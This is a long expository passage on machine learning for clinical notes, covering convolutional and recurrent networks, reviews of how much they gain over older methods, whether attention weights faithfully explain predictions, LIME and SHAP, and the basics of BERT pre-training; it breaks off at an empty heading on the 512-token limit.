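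Training adjusts every part of the model, including the word vectors, to make the annotators' labels more probable. An engineer therefore no longer has to guess which clues might help, such as the ending of a drug name, but also can't look up which ones did. A CRF with hand-built features has a weight for each feature, such as "the next word is 'tube'", whereas the CRF here receives a list of unnamed numbers that each depend on every word in the sentence.

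The tagger still can't handle some of the note's difficulties. It splits text at full stops and line breaks and processes one sentence at a time, so nothing in the first half of the note can affect how it tags "Continue ceftriaxone" in the pasted plan.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network looks for short telltale phrases anywhere in a text. It slides a filter, which is a list of learned weights w, over every run of h neighbouring words and computes

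aᵢ = max(0, w · [xᵢ, …, xᵢ₊ₕ₋₁] + b)

If a filter two words wide learns to give a high value to "alcohol abuse", it will also give a high value to "EtOH abuse", because "EtOH", a common abbreviation for alcohol, has a similar vector. The network keeps only each filter's highest value in the document (max pooling), and a final layer weights these values to produce the network's output.

Keeping only the maximum value, or max pooling, suits long notes, in which a few words may determine the classification. Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, also tried a simpler model that scored every word vector and averaged the scores over the note. It did no better than chance, because a typical note can have more than 4,000 words and averaging diluted the scores of the informative ones. However, max pooling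 discards where a phrase appeared and how often, so convolutional networks are better suited to classifying documents than to marking phrases.

### What 212 papers used

By 2019 there were enough papers on these methods to justify a large review. *Deep learning in clinical natural language processing*, by Wu, Roberts and colleagues, appeared online that December. The reviewers searched three databases that cover medicine and science broadly (MEDLINE, EMBASE and Scopus) and two that cover computing (from the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for Computational Linguistics). They screened 1,737 articles and kept 212, all of which applied deep learning to text from health records, and collected 25 variables on each.

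Recurrent networks appeared in 60.8% of the papers and word2vec in 74.1%. Text classification, entity recognition and relation extraction together made up 89.2% of the tasks, and the rest were spread across many rarer ones. Most papers adapted or applied existing methods, while 20.8% offered a new one. Researchers in language processing took up deep learning first, but those in medical informatics published the most. *Medical Information Extraction in the Age of Deep Learning* (Hahn and Oleynik, 2020) cites the review's finding that 71% of the text collections were in English and 20% in Chinese.

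The number of publications more than doubled each year through 2018, so more papers appeared in 2018 than in all earlier years combined. The percentages therefore mostly reflect research from shortly before transformers, the next kind of network, were applied to clinical notes in 2019.

This growth also started from very little. Fu and colleagues counted all methods of concept extraction up to June 2019 and found neural networks in only 8% of papers. The two results are compatible because Wu, Roberts and colleagues included only papers that used deep learning. They too concluded that the field had not yet fully adopted deep learning.

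The review counted methods and did not pool accuracy scores, so it did not establish that recurrent networks were more accurate than other methods. Part of the 60.8% reflects the mix of tasks, because researchers preferred recurrent networks for entity recognition, one of the most common tasks. The review's three research questions concerned the methods, scope and context of the research. Its abstract reports no finding on whether the 212 papers explained their systems' decisions or gave enough detail for others to repeat the work. Studies that ran old and new systems on the same notes are needed to show whether the new methods were better.

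### Ten conditions in discharge summaries

Gehrmann and colleagues made such a comparison for patient phenotyping, the task of deciding from a patient's record whether the patient has a given condition. They had clinicians and clinical researchers label 1,610 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III for ten conditions, with each summary labeled at least twice. Agreement between annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.71 for chronic neurological disease to 0.95 for depression. The researchers trained on 70% of the notes, used 10% to choose settings and tested on 20%, keeping each patient's notes together in one of the three sets.

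The older approach used the Mayo Clinic's cTAKES system to find medical concepts in each note, then fed the concept counts to a conventional classifier, with negated mentions counted separately. One version used every concept, and another used only those that clinicians had listed as relevant to the condition. A third baseline used only word counts. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Condition | Convolutional network | All concepts | Clinicians' concepts | Word counts |
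|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Advanced heart disease | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Advanced lung disease | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Chronic neurological disease | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Chronic pain | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Substance abuse | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Obesity | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
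| Psychiatric disorders | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Depression | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The network had the best F1 for eight of the ten conditions. Its median gain over the better of the two concept-based versions for each condition was seven points, with a range from a two-point loss to a 26-point gain. The lists of relevant concepts, which took the clinicians a lot of work, gave no statistically significant improvement over using every concept.

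Individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern because the test set contained few patients with each condition. For obesity, every model's recall is a multiple of 5%, which fits a test set with only 20 positive notes. The alcohol figures fit a test set with 28 positive notes, and the network and the all-concepts version each found 22 of them. The network scored lower on alcohol because it raised four false alarms, one more than the all-concepts version.

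Which method did better could also depend on the metric. Gehrmann and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC) as well as F1. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For chronic pain, the network had a slightly higher F1 score than the clinicians' concepts but a lower AUC (0.73 against 0.85). A team that wanted a ranked list of patients to check by hand would have done better with the older method.

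Two other features of the design may have helped the network. Its word vectors were trained on all the discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, including the text of the test notes, though not their labels. All the notes also came from one hospital, so the study does not show which approach would have transferred better to another. Experts still had to label the summaries, which took up to ten minutes each for all ten conditions and more than 500 hours for the whole set.

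The researchers also tested whether clinicians could make sense of the network. For each condition, they found the five phrases that most influenced its predictions, measured by how much a small change in a filter's output would change the model's error. They did the same for the concept-based model with a standard measure of feature importance. Clinicians then rated each item from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct indicator) without knowing where it came from. The network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the concepts 1.9. For advanced heart disease, the network's list included "cardiomyopathy, EF 15", which names a disease of the heart muscle and a very low pumping capacity, while the concept list began with magnesium.

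This was an early and unusually direct test, but it measured whether the phrases looked relevant, so an accurate account of a model that relies on the wrong clues should get low ratings. The lists were perhaps more useful for exposing such clues. The network's phrases for advanced heart disease included mentions of ordinary heart failure and bypass surgery, which were explicitly insufficient for that label under the annotation rules. The network had picked them up because they are common in the notes of patients with advanced disease.

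### Recurrent networks on the i2b2 tasks

For entity recognition, Liu and colleagues compared their LSTM with their own CRF, which had a full set of hand-built features, including parts of speech, word endings and dictionary matches. They tested both models on tasks from three i2b2 competitions: concept extraction (2010), finding clinical events (2012) and de-identification (2014). The last column below gives the best earlier published result they found for each task, always from a system with hand-built features.

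| Task and matching rule | Their own CRF | LSTM, word vectors only | LSTM with letters added | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, exact | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| 2012, overlap | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.917 |
| 2014, exact | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.936 |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The LSTM beat the CRF from the same laboratory by 1.5 to 2.1 points. It tied with the best feature-based systems on the 2010 task and beat them by well under a point on the other two. The 2010 comparison used the full original collection, so the LSTM's score of 0.858 is directly comparable with the competition winner's 0.852, a gain of about half a point after seven years of work that included the change of method.

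The LSTM did worse than the best earlier systems on some types of phrase, such as identification numbers, where its F1 was 0.919 against 0.927. These numbers have fixed formats that a rule can describe exactly, and the network had no rules or medical dictionaries. But it achieved a similar score without months of feature design, which may matter more than half a point of F1 to a hospital with few engineers.

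Much of the benefit came from the word vectors. *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF for Clinical Concept Extraction* trained the same kind of network on the smaller 2010 collection that remained available, with three different starting points. F1 was 0.781 with random vectors, 0.813 with word2vec and 0.839 with GloVe, a related method that learns from counts of words occurring together. All the pretrained vectors came from general text, and about a quarter of the words in the notes, mostly abbreviations and specialised terms, had no pretrained vector and so still started at random. The gain of nearly six points from unlabelled text is larger than any difference between an LSTM and a CRF in the table above. Unlabelled text had added almost nothing to the 2010 winner's system, which already had many hand-built features, whereas the network had nothing else to start from.

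### How large the gains were

Hahn and Oleynik surveyed about 100 publications from 2017 to early 2020 on finding diseases and drugs in medical text, and on linking drugs to related facts. They concluded that deep learning outperformed older methods, often by large margins. Some of their clearest evidence comes from research abstracts, not patient records. On one collection of abstracts in which disease names were marked, the best neural system had an F1 of 0.897 and the best older system had 0.821. On another, the scores were 0.893 and 0.862.

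The results on clinical notes are more mixed. The survey covers several systems tested on MADE 1.0, a collection of 1,092 notes from 21 cancer patients. The next table compares the best neural system with the best older one at marking each kind of phrase and at linking it to the right drug.

| Information | Marking, neural | Marking, older | Linking, neural | Linking, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
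| Drug name | 0.913 | 0.886 | – | – |
| Frequency | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.937 | 0.947 |
| Route | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| Dose | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Duration | 0.776 | 0.722 | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| Side effect | 0.635 | 0.511 | 0.660 | 0.731 |
| Reason for the drug | – | – | 0.809 | 0.779 |

In marking phrases, the networks barely improved on the older methods for frequency, route and dose, which doctors write in a few standard ways, such as "twice daily" or "by mouth". They improved by 12 points on side effects, which doctors can describe in almost any words. This fits how word vectors work, since an unfamiliar wording can have a vector close to that of a familiar one. In linking, the older methods scored higher on four of the six relations.

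Even the small gains in marking may be partly due to selection, because the neural scores are the best from three or four teams, while the older scores all come from one team's CRF. On route, two of the three networks scored slightly below that CRF. Each linking score comes from one team's system, so those differences may reflect the teams' skill as much as their methods.

Hahn and Oleynik urge great caution in comparing scores across papers, because results can change with how researchers split text into words, divide the data and tune their models. The choice of test text can matter more than the choice of model. One recurrent network for finding drug names scored 0.918 on entries from a drug database and 0.756 on research abstracts, both from the same annotated collection. Hahn and Oleynik also note that word vectors depend on their random starting values and on the order of the training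 text, so training twice on the same data can give different vectors.

A network could add very little where good rules already existed. The 2008 i2b2 competition asked teams to decide whether patients had obesity and 15 related diseases, and the four best systems were entirely rule-based. Yao, Mao and Luo (2019), in *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*, added a convolutional network to the overall winner's rules. Macro F1 rose from 0.8000 to 0.8016 on diseases that the notes mention explicitly, and from 0.6745 to 0.6768 on diseases that a reader has to infer. These small improvements were statistically significant over ten runs.

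Rare labels were one obstacle in the explicit task, which had four possible answers for each disease. Of more than 11,000 training labels, only 39 were "questionable" and 87 "absent", and depression had no examples of either. A network cannot learn a class it has never seen, so Yao and colleagues left these two answers to the rules. The network chose only between "present" and "unmentioned", and its input consisted of the disease phrases the rules had found and codes for medical concepts in the note. Most of the remaining errors came from those phrases, and when the rules missed a disease, the network usually missed it too.

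## Attention weights offered as explanations, 2018 to 2020

Networks that learn their own features replaced readable weights with unnamed numbers, which made their predictions harder to explain. Attention, which gives each word in a text its own weight, seemed to solve this problem. It made networks more accurate on long notes, and researchers could colour the words with the largest weights and present this heat map as the reason for a prediction. In 2019 researchers began to dispute whether the weights explain predictions, and both sides tested their claims partly on clinical notes.

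### Faithful and plausible explanations

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that no single definition of interpretability suits every field, but that an interpretable model usually has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules. A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has produced its output. According to Rudin, such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it.

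Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia in notes from two hospitals. One is a chest hospital where most patients have pneumonia and every note begins with the hospital's letterhead, and the network learns to use only the letterhead. An explanation tool then highlights "fever", "cough" and "crackles". Doctors would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful because those words had no effect on the prediction. Highlighting the letterhead would look absurd, but it would be faithful and far more useful, because it would show the hospitals that the network will fail elsewhere.

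Something similar has happened with X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could recognise the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. A network trained on both sources to detect pneumonia reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

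Doctors cannot detect the letterhead problem by judging whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A better test is to change the input. If the highlighted words drove the decision, deleting them should change it, and keeping only those words should preserve it. In the pneumonia example, deleting "fever", "cough" and "crackles" would not change the prediction. These tests have weaknesses too, since they usually assume that each word contributes independently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

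### A weighted sum

Attention usually works on the output of another network, such as an LSTM, which has already produced a hidden state hₜ for each word. A common version, which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested, has three steps:

sₜ = v · tanh(Whₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

The first line gives each word a score. The second, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The network learns v, W, b and θ in training.

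Because the last step is a sum, each word's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by θ · hₜ, which is the evidence for the diagnosis in that word's hidden state. Here is an invented case for the phrase "fever and cough":

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| and | 0.0 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 |
| cough | 1.0 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.49 |

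The contributions add up to 2.40, which gives a probability of σ(2.40) = 0.92. A heat map would show "fever" in the darkest colour, but it would not show whether a word counted for or against the diagnosis, because attention weights are always positive and the sign comes from the evidence column.

### CAML and medical coding

A single set of attention weights per note does not suit medical coding well, because the words that support a diabetes code differ from those that support a code for a heart valve operation. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) therefore built CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), a network with a separate attention pattern for each code.

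CAML first runs convolutional filters ten words wide over a discharge summary, which gives a list of numbers h(n) for each position n. Each code c has its own learned vector u(c), and the network computes

α(c, n) = exp(u(c) · h(n)) / Σₘ exp(u(c) · h(m))

v(c) = Σₙ α(c, n) h(n)

p(c) = σ(β(c) · v(c) + b(c))

The first line gives the weight of position n for code c, the second gives a summary of the note for that code, and the third gives the code's probability. Max pooling instead produces one summary of the note for all codes.

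Mullenbach and colleagues trained and tested CAML on MIMIC-III with all 8,922 codes. The average summary has about 16 codes. In the table, precision at 8 is the share of a system's eight highest-scoring codes that are correct.

| System | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Precision at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.272 | 0.011 | 0.542 |
| Convolutional network with max pooling | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.581 |
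| Recurrent network | 0.417 | 0.038 | 0.585 |
| CAML | 0.539 | 0.088 | 0.709 |

Attention raised micro F1 by 12 points over max pooling. The very low macro F1 shows that CAML still missed most rare codes. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system with perfect results on the 500 most common codes and no predictions for the others would have a micro F1 of 0.842 and a macro F1 of 0.052. The benefit of attention depended on the number of codes. On a task with only the 50 most common codes, the max-pooling network scored slightly higher than CAML, with a micro F1 of 0.625 against 0.614.

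### The physician's judgement

To test the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues asked one physician to judge text extracted for 100 random codes that CAML had predicted. For each code, four methods each extracted the four-word phrase they ranked most important, and the physician saw each phrase with five words of context on either side. The physician did not know which method had produced which passage, selected every passage that adequately explained the code, and could mark a selected passage "highly informative".

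| Source of the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression weights | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network with max pooling | 36 | 13 |

The most revealing comparison is with the code-description method, which searches the note for the phrase most similar to the code's official title and never uses a trained network. It did about as well as CAML's attention, so the physician's ratings measure how plausible a passage is and are no evidence that it drove the network's decision. The description method had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where it found no matching phrase, about 12% of note-code pairs in the test set. With one physician and 100 codes, the differences between the top two methods are too small to matter.

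As with the phrases in Gehrmann and colleagues' study, a passage with a low rating may still have influenced the network's prediction. For a systolic heart failure code, the physician did not select CAML's passage about a leaking mitral valve, but the network may have relied on it because the two conditions often occur together.

Other researchers checked their explanations less thoroughly. In *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network* (2020), Chen, Dong and colleagues predicted readmission for 736 heart failure patients from coded data and compared the most heavily weighted items with clinical guidelines. The paper that introduced *ClinicalBERT* (2019) illustrates the model's interpretability by showing one of the model's 144 attention patterns on a single sentence. Amjad, Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 16 studies of explainable language processing in healthcare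 and found attention to be the dominant approach.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace, who cite CAML among the papers that present attention as interpretable, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Both should hold if the weights are faithful.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention ranking of words with rankings from two other measures. The gradient measures how much the output changes for a very small change in a word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

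They first changed the weights by shuffling them at random among the words, 100 times per text. They then searched for an "adversarial" set of weights, one that differed as much as possible from the original while moving the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

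Most of their data came from film reviews, news and other general text, but two tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. One was to decide whether a patient had a diabetes code, and the other was to tell chronic from acute anaemia. For the LSTM, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.38 to 0.47 on these tasks, and leave-one-out gave similar values. For a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, τ with gradients was 0.68 to 0.81.

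Given this difference, a likely cause is that an LSTM's hidden state at one word also reflects the words around it. In the "fever and cough" example, the evidence in the three hidden states could then be 2.5, 2.3 and 2.4. Any attention weights would give a probability between 0.91 and 0.92, even if they put everything on "and".

The diabetes results depended on what the network predicted. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights that preserved the prediction were easy to find. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words strongly associated with diabetes determine the positive predictions. They treat these predictions as an exception to their general finding that attention weights do not explain predictions.

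Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) ran similar tests on clinical notes alone in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. They used MIMIC-III and the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. After training, they also replaced the learned attention weights with weights derived from a logistic regression on word counts. The table gives the AUC for each task.

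| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Attention weights replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Attention clearly made the LSTM more accurate, but replacing the learned weights with often considerably different ones reduced accuracy only slightly on four of the five tasks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the LSTM's attention weights and gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49, and changing the weights left most of its predictions unchanged.

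Attention also only raised the LSTM's performance to that of logistic regression, whose weights people can read directly. This fits Rudin's argument that accurate models can also be interpretable, although Rudin makes it mainly for structured data with meaningful variables. The argument does not hold for all clinical text, since logistic regression scored about half of CAML's micro F1 in Mullenbach and colleagues' coding experiment.

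### The reply

Wiegreffe, who had also worked on CAML, and Pinter challenged the adversarial experiment in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted that attention weights correlated weakly with gradients, but objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without changing the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights. They also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second one does not make the first false.

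They ran four tests of their own. They froze attention at equal weights for all words, to see whether the task needed attention at all. They retrained the LSTM from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary anyway. They also trained a complete adversarial network to match the original's predictions with different attention, by minimising

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

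where λ sets how hard training pushes the attention away from the original. Finally, they gave various attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without context, to find out whether the weights were useful outside the network that had produced them. The table shows the F1 scores on the two clinical tasks.

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
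| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple model, weights from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The adversarial networks kept their accuracy with attention that diverged from the original by 0.41 for diabetes and 0.48 for anaemia. This supports Jain and Wallace, because a properly trained network can reach the same decisions with quite different weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not extend the method to question answering or to judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the result may be specific to classification.

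The best evidence for the other side comes from the simple model, which did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. The LSTM's attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't establish that the LSTM's prediction depended on those words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also emphasise how poorly the simple model performed with the adversarial weights, but the clinical results are less clear. For this test they used adversarial networks trained with a higher λ than those in the third row. On diabetes, the adversarial network's F1 had fallen to 0.690, so its weights may have worked poorly because the network itself was less accurate. On anaemia, where the adversarial network stayed accurate, its weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the large share of positive cases and to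 a few telltale words that made the original attention hard to replace.

Retraining the network from new random starting values also changed the weights considerably on notes without a diabetes code. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversarial weights for those notes are less remarkable than they had seemed. The variation between training runs is still a problem for a hospital, because retraining the same network on the same notes could give doctors a different explanation.

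The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but agree that the adversarial results should worry anyone seeking the one faithful account of a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere if the test is strict enough, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. The diabetes results suit this approach, because attention was fairly informative when a few words in the note decided the answer, and much less so when the network predicted that the disease was absent, which no single passage shows.

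### Unstable weights in a Korean diabetes study

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined the stability of attention more directly in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*. They used coded answers and measurements from a national health survey of 33,065 people, with no clinical text. They trained networks to identify people with diabetes from more than 120 variables and deliberately included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose the disease.

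They divided the data into ten parts and trained each type of network ten times, leaving out a different part each time. Two of the four types used ordinary attention, one with a single attention layer and the other with 20. Both were accurate, with AUCs of 0.948 and 0.968 respectively, but the average correlation between attention weights from different training runs was only 0.01 and 0.1. The ten networks of each of these two types therefore ranked the variables in almost unrelated ways.

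The other two types treated each attention weight as uncertain and estimated a probability distribution for it. Their weights were much more consistent across runs, with average correlations of 0.99 and 0.66. However, these networks spread attention thinly over nearly all the variables, so very few stood out. All four types gave the amount of walking one of their six highest weights, but none did so for fasting glucose.

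The absence of glucose makes the explanations implausible, but it doesn't prove them unfaithful, because a network can predict diabetes from other, related variables. The data preparation may also have distorted the weights. Kim and colleagues scaled ordinary values to between 0 and 1 but entered missing values as 99,999. Since these networks multiply each input by its attention weight, a missing value could have a large effect on the output even with a very small weight. The study is a useful warning about instability, but its numbers may not apply to attention over the words of a note.

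### LIME and SHAP on one sentence

Two popular post hoc methods work by changing the input, running the model again and attributing changes in its output to individual words. Neither requires access to the model's inner workings.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a sentence describes a drug reaction, and gives 0.90 for "New rash after ceftriaxone". LIME makes altered copies of the sentence by deleting words at random, and runs the network on each. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple linear model g to the network's outputs f by minimising

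Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy and π(z) its closeness weight. A limit on the number of words in g keeps the explanation short. In this invented example, LIME deletes only "rash" and "ceftriaxone":

| Text | Network's output | Closeness weight | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rash after ceftriaxone | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| New rash after | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| New after ceftriaxone | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
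| New after | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.15 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at −0.15 and adds 0.55 for "rash" and 0.45 for "ceftriaxone"; these two added amounts are the explanation. The fit is imperfect, and even gives a negative probability when neither word is present, because the network responds mainly to the two words together and a linear model can only add separate effects. The amounts also depend on the closeness weights. If these weights fall to 0.1 for one deletion and 0.01 for two, "rash" gets 0.65 and "ceftriaxone" gets 0.55, even though the network has not changed.

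SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, removes this arbitrary choice. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of words, and the sum covers every set S of words other than word i. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second is the change in output from adding word i to S.

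Two words can be added in two orders. Adding "rash" first raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, and adding it after "ceftriaxone" raises it from 0.20 to 0.90. The value of "rash" is the average of these increases, 0.20 and 0.70, which is 0.45. For "ceftriaxone" the increases are 0.10 and 0.60, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up separate effects, only Shapley values have this property, give absent words a value of zero, and never lower a word's value when its contribution grows.

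Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as texts get longer. A 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets of words, and the average discharge summary in the CAML experiment has nearly 1,500 words. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, therefore fits a linear model to a sample of subsets, as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), such approximations assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of words. "Chest" and "pain", for example, often occur together.

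Both methods also test the network on text that no clinician would write, such as "New after ceftriaxone", so its output may reveal little about how it handles real notes. LIME's random sampling is another weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to it, but *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) rates LIME's stability as low. Ribeiro and colleagues' version of LIME for text also records only whether a word is present, so it would give a single weight to both mentions of ceftriaxone in the invented progress note, one as the cause of the rash and the other in the outdated plan.

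Still, because LIME and SHAP measure how the model responds, they can expose a shortcut like the letterhead. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one of the words the classifier relied on was "Posting", part of the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

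In medical coding, attention weights take less computation to produce than LIME explanations. LIME may have to run a network thousands of times to explain a prediction, whereas CAML produces its attention weights while it assigns the codes. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) reports that attention with separate weights for each code remained the most common approach in automated coding because it handles long notes efficiently.

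## Transformers trained on clinical notes, 2019 to 2023

In CAML and similar networks, attention was one layer on top of a convolutional or recurrent network. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses attention in every layer and has no recurrent network. Most clinical researchers adopted BERT, a version that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in 2018. Google had trained it on books and Wikipedia, and from 2019 several teams trained it further on hospital notes. Scores rose on most public tests, and both the new kind of network and the clinical text contributed.

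### One word, two vectors

Word2vec gives "MS" a single vector, whichever disease the writer meant. A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each word, but then recomputes it from the rest of the passage. It multiplies each word's vector by three learned tables of weights to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

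The first line compares word i's query with every word's key and, as in earlier attention, applies softmax to the scores to get weights. The second line uses these weights to add up the values, which gives word i a new vector. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, stops the scores from becoming too large. This is called self-attention because the queries and keys come from the same passage.

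Suppose each value has two numbers, the first high for heart terms and the second high for nerve terms. "MS" has the value (0.5, 0.5), "murmur" has (1, 0) and "numbness" has (0, 1). In the note "MS, murmur", the new vector for "MS" is a weighted sum of the two values. If the weights are 0.4 for "MS" and 0.6 for "murmur", the sum is 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.6 × (1, 0), or (0.8, 0.2). The same weights in "MS, numbness" give (0.2, 0.8), so "MS" has a different vector in each note.

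The smaller version of BERT runs 12 of these computations side by side in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 144 attention patterns. A heat map of one pattern therefore shows very little of how the model reached its output. Since a weighted sum ignores word order, BERT also adds a vector for each word's position.

In *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) computed vectors for the word "cold" in 30 sentences from websites and clinical notes, then plotted them in two dimensions. With the larger BERT, the vectors formed two fairly clear groups, one for cold temperatures and one for cold as a symptom. The two meanings were mixed together with the general version of ELMo, an earlier model that uses LSTMs to produce context-dependent vectors.

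BERT also splits uncommon words into pieces, or tokens. It breaks "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", whereas a doctor would split off "-itis", which means inflammation. The pieces may have little medical meaning, but they let the model process a misspelling like "metoprlol" that is missing from its vocabulary.

### Guessing hidden words

The first of BERT's two training stages, pre-training, needs no labels. The software picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict them from the rest of the passage. If "ceftriaxone" is hidden in "New rash after ceftriaxone, abx stopped this am", the model can use "rash" on the left and "abx" on the right. If it gives the correct word a probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

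The software replaces only 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, because the marker never appears in the tasks that follow. It replaces another 10% with random tokens and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one passage follows another. Their training text had 3.3 billion words.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers add an output layer and train the whole model on labelled examples. The 2010 i2b2 task has seven labels, so with the smaller BERT the new layer has about 5,400 weights (7 × 768). Pre-training has already set the model's other 110 million weights to useful values, so a few hundred annotated notes can be enough. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most a few hours on a single graphics processor.

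### The 512-token limit

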